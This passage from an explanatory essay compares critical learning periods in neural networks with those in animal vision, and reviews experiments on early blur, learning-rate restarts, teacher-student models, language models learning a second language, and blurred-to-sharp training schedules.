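| Early training fixes what the network can learn | Early, even at a constant learning rate | Loss remains | Much of the loss remains | Loss disappears |
| The learning-rate schedule | When little learning remains afterwards | Loss remains if the rate is low | Most of the loss disappears | Little help if the rate stays low |
| Habits that limit exploration | While the agent would normally explore | Loss disappears | Little help | Helps if the buffer holds useful experience |
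| Overfitting to early experience | While the buffer is small, especially with many updates per step | Loss remains | No clear prediction | Loss disappears |

The first and last views agree in two columns, but filling the buffer with varied experience from another agent before training begins would distinguish them. Early blur should then do much less harm if overfitting to scarce data causes the loss, but about as much harm as before if the cause is the network's first stage of learning, because the network itself is still new.

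The guidance view also needs a direct test, because its central claim is about the timing of guidance, not blur. The test would start guidance at different times and train every group until it reached the same level of performance. If late starters needed no more guided steps than early ones, the training budget would explain the apparent critical period. If they needed many more, or never reached that level, training the groups to imitate the same recording could show whether the late starters' networks or their exploration had changed.

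All of this would take many more runs than the existing experiments used. Many of the robot arms and landing agents seem to have either succeeded or failed outright. With results like that, an experiment needs about 23 seeds per group, compared with the three in the ViZDoom experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

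## How far the comparison with animal development holds

Achille and colleagues designed their experiments to resemble animal studies, and several results match. In both networks and kittens, longer early deprivation does more harm, and the harm from a deprivation of fixed length peaks when it starts early and declines as the start moves later.

The kind of disturbance also matters in similar ways for networks and animals. Networks recovered better from random noise than from blur, and rearing animals in darkness can lengthen their critical period and lessen the effects of deprivation. Networks trained on upside-down pictures recovered almost completely, and even adult humans can adapt quickly to lenses that invert their vision. In macaque monkeys, the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the visual cortex rises rapidly early in development and then falls throughout life, and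 the Fisher information in a network's weights also rises and then falls.

Some of these parallels are inexact. The people who adapted to inverted vision had grown up seeing the world the right way up, whereas the networks started with inverted images and later adapted to upright ones. A closer human equivalent would be an infant who wore inverting lenses from birth.

Darkness in animals and noise in networks may also do less harm for different reasons. Darkness slows the maturation of visual circuits and so extends the critical period, according to the review *CNS critical periods*. A network trained on noise, however, keeps changing its weights as it memorises the label of each pattern. Achille and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that light receptors in the eye remain active in the dark and that noise is the best model of this background activity.

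Synapse counts and Fisher information also measure different things. An animal loses synapses, but a network keeps all its connections. The network's Fisher information can fall just because its predictions have become more confident.

### What the curves compare

Achille and colleagues acknowledge several mismatches between their curves and those for kittens. They blurred pictures to imitate a cataract, but compared the results with those from kittens that had one eye closed, because there were too few data on cataracts in animals to draw a similar curve. The tests also differ, since researchers measure a kitten's acuity by whether it can tell a striped pattern from plain grey, while the networks had to classify photographs.

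The curves match in shape but not in scale. The researchers rescaled the vertical axis to show normal development alongside sensitivity, and there is no independent way to say how many days of a kitten's life correspond to an epoch. To draw smooth curves through the published animal data, they used the formula

f(t) = exp(−(t − d)/τ₁) − k exp(−(t − d)/τ₂)

where t is the animal's age. The four constants d, k, τ₁ and τ₂ were free to take whatever values fitted best. If τ₁ is the larger of the two time constants, f peaks at

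t = d + ln(kτ₁/τ₂) / (1/τ₂ − 1/τ₁)

Changing d shifts the whole curve earlier or later, and the other constants set how steeply it rises and falls, so the formula can describe many curves that rise quickly and decline slowly. The sensitivity data came from only 14 kittens, so the resemblance between the smooth curves is modest evidence of a shared mechanism.

Another mismatch affects the central claim that the damage is permanent. The networks were tested after 160 final epochs of sharp pictures, but the kittens in the corresponding graph were tested as soon as the closed eye was opened. The kitten curve therefore shows the immediate effect of deprivation, while the network curve shows what remained after recovery. These can differ greatly. *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses*, a study of cats with amblyopia, notes that reopening the eye during the critical period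 leads to substantial recovery, sometimes to the level of the other eye.

Closing one of a kitten's eyes gives the other eye a competitive advantage. Blurring whole pictures is more like a cataract in both eyes, because it degrades the network's only input. The two-input networks of Kleinman and colleagues are a better match for kittens with one eye closed, but the damage to those networks was mainly a change in how much they relied on each input.

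### How animal critical periods open and close

In the visual cortex, a critical period begins when certain inhibitory neurons mature. These neurons release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less active. The most important seem to be fast-firing cells that contain the protein parvalbumin. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, a review, explains that researchers can start the critical period earlier by making inhibitory circuits mature early or by giving young animals benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA.

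Genetic experiments support this account. Mice without a working gene for one of the enzymes that make GABA show no shift in the cortex when one eye is closed. Benzodiazepines restore both the missing inhibition and the plasticity, according to *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome*. *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* reports that the critical period comes about 10 days early in mice that lack another gene, *Mecp2*, which is a large change for a period that normally runs from about day 26 to day 32 of life.

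Other molecules later act as brakes on plasticity. Some form perineuronal nets, which are meshes of proteins and sugars around certain neurons, especially the parvalbumin cells. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* also lists inhibitory signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and Lynx1, a protein that alters the balance between excitation and inhibition. Hensch, a neuroscientist who studies these mechanisms, identifies five sites at which the brain regulates critical periods, so no single brake explains why they close.

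Dissolving the perineuronal nets with an enzyme can reopen the critical period in an adult animal, so that closing one eye again shifts the cortex's responses towards the other eye. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, conclude from such experiments that the nets help to keep the critical period closed. Reopening it makes the adult brain better able to recover, but also vulnerable to deprivation again.

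A change in experience can also reopen the critical period. Keeping adult rodents in the dark and then returning them to the light restores plasticity and can help them recover from severe amblyopia. This works even in mice as old as 535 days, according to *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults*.

Darkness does not always lead to better recovery, however. In *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure* (Erchova, Vasalauskaite and colleagues, 2017), young mice spent a month with one eye closed and then a week in the dark. The balance between their eyes recovered slightly faster than in mice not kept in the dark, but after three weeks both groups had reached a similar level. In the amblyopic cats, darkness promoted the recovery of cortical responses but not of the shape of the nerve fibres that carry signals to the cortex. An animal can therefore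 regain function while some physical effects of deprivation remain.

### Is a learning-rate restart like reopening the window?

Pawlak's restarts removed most of the damage from early blur, an effect similar to that of lifting a molecular brake. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) make this comparison directly in *A critical period for developing face recognition*. They trained ResNet50 to recognise 50 people from 37,000 photographs, blurring all of the face except the eyes in some runs and all except the mouth in others. They then switched to fully sharp faces at epoch 15 or 80 and continued training until epoch 150.

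A network that saw sharp faces throughout reached 87.3% accuracy. After a switch at epoch 15, networks that had started with sharp eyes reached 85.7% and those that had started with sharp mouths reached 84.7%. A switch at epoch 80 brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues call the early recovery full in their discussion, but by their own figures it was only partial.

The late group also had less chance to recover. It had 70 epochs of sharp faces instead of 135, and its learning rate had fallen from 0.01 to below 0.001. The researchers tested the effect of the learning rate by raising it at epoch 80. For the networks that had started with sharp mouths, a rate of 0.001 brought accuracy to 80.5%, and 0.01 worked best. This is good evidence that the low rate limited their recovery, but it does not show how much of the remaining gap was due to the shorter recovery period.

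In another experiment, the researchers replaced sharp eyes with sharp mouths, or the reverse. After an early switch, the networks relied mainly on the more recent feature, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a network's first experience fixes what it learns. After a late switch, they kept relying on the original feature, and their accuracy fell.

Wang and colleagues chose the first 30 epochs as the critical period because accuracy rises fastest then. They did not measure when recovery starts to fail. They also confirmed the contrast by switching at epochs 10 and 90, but these are too far apart to show when the critical period ends.

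Raising a network's learning rate in a restart is somewhat like reopening a critical period in an animal by removing perineuronal nets. Both relax a restriction on late change, but the brain still needs good experience afterwards to learn to use a neglected eye, and the network still needs it to learn filters for fine detail.

The learning rate scales the updates of all the weights at once, whereas the molecular brakes on plasticity in animals act on particular cells and connections. Training schedules that start with the highest learning rate also have no counterpart to the opening of a critical period, since plasticity in animals is low until inhibition matures.

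Timing is also controlled differently. In animals, darkness can delay the end of the critical period, whereas the learning rate in the main blur experiments followed a fixed schedule. Wang and colleagues used a rule closer to the animal case, halving the rate only after five epochs without improvement. However, networks that switched to sharp faces reused the rates from the original run, so their new experience could not affect the schedule.

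A stricter test of whether a restart reopens a critical period would apply the deficit again after the restart. When researchers remove the brakes on plasticity in an adult animal, closing one eye can again change its cortex. If a restart reopens a critical period in the same sense, temporarily blurring the images soon after it should do more lasting damage than the same blur without a restart, even if both networks then receive the same training on sharp images.

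### Biochemical cause or by-product of learning

In the standard biological account, biochemical changes control when experience can rewire the brain. Achille and colleagues speculate that brains may instead lose information plasticity first, as their artificial networks do, and prune connections as a consequence. On this view, the biochemical mechanisms may have evolved in response to constraints that affect any system that learns.

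The experiments on mice count against the strongest version of this idea, that the biochemistry is only a by-product of what the animal has learned. Researchers shifted the timing of the critical period with drugs and genetic changes, and reopened it by dissolving the perineuronal nets. These experiments show how the brakes on plasticity work but don't explain why they evolved. Evolution may have favoured brakes that take effect when further reorganisation is no longer worthwhile.

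Results from artificial networks show that early disturbances can do lasting harm without any biochemical brake, but they cannot establish that similar harm in a brain has the same cause. Achille and colleagues say they do not aim to establish networks as a valid model of the brain. Biologists also have not settled the basic question of whether critical periods belong mainly to networks of neurons or to individual cells, according to *Mitochondrial ROS and HIF-1α signaling mediate synaptic plasticity in the critical period*.

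Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, use a mathematical model to compare two explanations for critical periods. In one, a genetic switch permanently changes the rules of learning. In the other, the rules stay the same, but an early disturbance sends the learner towards a different solution. Lee and colleagues argue that the second explanation fits better with sleeper effects like those in children treated for cataracts.

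Their model has two small networks. A *teacher* with fixed weights W* supplies the correct answers, and a *student* learns to reproduce them. To disturb early learning, the researchers first train the student on an altered teacher with weights

W̃ = γW* + √(1 − γ²) Z

where Z is random and γ sets how similar the two teachers are. If γ is 1, they are identical. At γ = 0.95, the random part has a weight of about 0.31.

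Lee and colleagues trained students on altered teachers with γ at 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95 for a million steps, then on the true teacher for another 4 million. All of them ended with a higher error than a student trained for 4 million steps on the true teacher alone, even though they had learned a good approximation of the task before the switch. The researchers explain that a student's hidden units normally specialise, each coming to match a different unit in the teacher. If training on the altered teacher ends before the units have fully specialised, the student can get stuck near a saddle point, a nearly flat part of the loss surface where learning is very slow.

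In another experiment, the researchers temporarily froze the weights leading into some of the student's hidden units. If the freeze lasted too long, those units stayed inactive after it ended, so the student had less capacity for the true task. With enough random error added to the teacher's answers, the inactive units eventually recovered.

In the model, a disturbance can have long-lasting effects even when the rules of learning stay the same. But the results are preliminary, and a slow escape from a saddle point may delay learning without permanently impairing it. The altered teacher also always came first, so the experiment does not show whether the same disturbance would do less harm later.

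### Learning a second language

If critical periods follow from learning itself, other successful learners should have them too. Language is a natural test because people usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language completely, but children can. Some Korean children adopted by French families later showed no sign of recognizing Korean, although they had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

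Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models with about 130 million weights each. They trained some models on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English for six, and others on English and the first language alternately from the start. The text for each language contained 600 million tokens (words or parts of words).

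The models that started English late did as well in English as those trained on it from the beginning, or better. They also quickly forgot their first language once training on it stopped. Neither result resembles the human pattern. The researchers then extended training to 48 epochs per language to give the first language more time to become fixed, but the models still forgot it.

To imitate a biological loss of plasticity, Constantinescu and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first language. During training on the second language, the model minimises

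L_second + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_second is the loss on the second language, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after training on the first language and Fᵢ is its Fisher information at that point. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the models retained more of their first language but learned the second less well, and longer training did not remove the disadvantage.

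Achille and colleagues explain critical periods by proposing that strong connections form early and then change little. In the language models, however, high Fisher information alone did not protect the first language. The weights changed enough to erase it unless the penalty limited those changes.

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not a necessary result of successful learning. They consider their results only weak evidence that humans need an innate mechanism. Achille and colleagues claim only that critical periods can emerge from learning, so the two conclusions are compatible.

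Some features of the experiment favour late learners. A model that learns English second spends all its latest updates on English, while one that learns both languages together divides them between the two. The researchers also restarted the learning rate when the second language began, which they acknowledge may have prevented critical periods from appearing. Such a restart is standard practice when a language model moves to a new task, but in the blur experiments it is a remedy applied to an otherwise normal schedule. Whether a network has a critical period can therefore depend on which schedule the experimenter treats as normal.

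The models' grammar was also imperfect. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 75% of the time, compared with 89% for people. A critic could argue that these models had not learned their first language well enough for it to interfere with the second.

A recent follow-up does not resolve these doubts. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a model with about 7 million weights on 2,490 English sentences and then on the same number in German or Finnish. Elastic weight consolidation reduced changes to the important weights by about 6% and barely affected the model's internal representations. But they ran each condition only once and did not vary when they introduced the second language, so the experiment does not test for a critical period, as they point out.

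### From blurred to sharp vision

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* describes a training schedule modelled on how infants' visual acuity improves over their first months. On CIFAR-10, networks train on strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, mostly on less blurred images for the next 27, and mostly on sharp images for the remaining 160.

The researchers tested the networks on clean pictures and on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, frost and fog. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the networks got wrong:

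| Network and dataset | Clean: normal training | Clean: blurred to sharp | Corrupted: normal training | Corrupted: blurred to sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.13 | 6.77 | 31.19 | 27.83 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.24 | 6.92 | 25.03 | 18.78 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.55 | 10.37 | 28.67 | 20.37 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 10.96 | 15.98 | 51.86 | 49.03 |

The researchers present this as a challenge to Achille and colleagues, but all four networks did worse on clean pictures after starting with blur, as Achille and colleagues also found. The researchers call the drop marginal, yet ResNet-50 lost about five percentage points on clean pictures and gained less than three on corrupted ones.

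Early blur can both help and harm a network because it encourages the network to rely on broad shapes instead of fine detail. Noise and many other corruptions disrupt fine detail, so a network that depends on it less makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. On a clean photograph, however, the network makes less use of detail that would be helpful. Networks trained with early blur also did worse when the brightness or contrast changed.

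The new schedule is also much milder than the harmful ones in the original experiments, where the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs. It introduces sharp images at epoch 40 and replaces the strongest blur with a mixture of blur levels long before that.

However, the blur never disappears completely, because each stage also includes pictures at the earlier levels of blur, in proportion to how long the stages for those levels lasted. In the last stage, (13 + 27)/200, or 20%, of the pictures are still blurred. This makes it difficult to attribute the benefit to *early* blur.

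A control experiment suggests that most of the developmental schedule's improvement on corrupted pictures comes from including some blurred pictures in training, regardless of when they appear. When the researchers blurred a random 20% of pictures throughout training, ResNet-18's error on corrupted pictures was 18.0%, compared with 17.6% for the developmental schedule and 24.6% for normal training in the same set of comparisons. Random blurring therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement, and its error on clean pictures was slightly lower than the developmental schedule's.

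The result of another control is harder to explain. Networks that saw only blurred pictures for 20 epochs and then only sharp ones for 180 had an error of 20.2% on sharp pictures. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to recognise blurred pictures should not make a network worse at recognising sharp ones. The result also conflicts with the original experiments, in which such a short period of blur did little lasting harm. Some other detail of the training may be responsible.

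Evidence from people gives some support to the idea that poor early vision can be useful. *Face-specific identification impairments following sight-providing treatment* (2024) followed patients who were born blind and later gained sight. Those whose acuity after treatment was similar to a newborn's became better at identifying both objects and faces. The researchers suggest that starting with blurred vision may reduce the lasting difficulty with faces that can follow late treatment. But they did not assign patients to different levels of acuity, so other differences between patients could have contributed.
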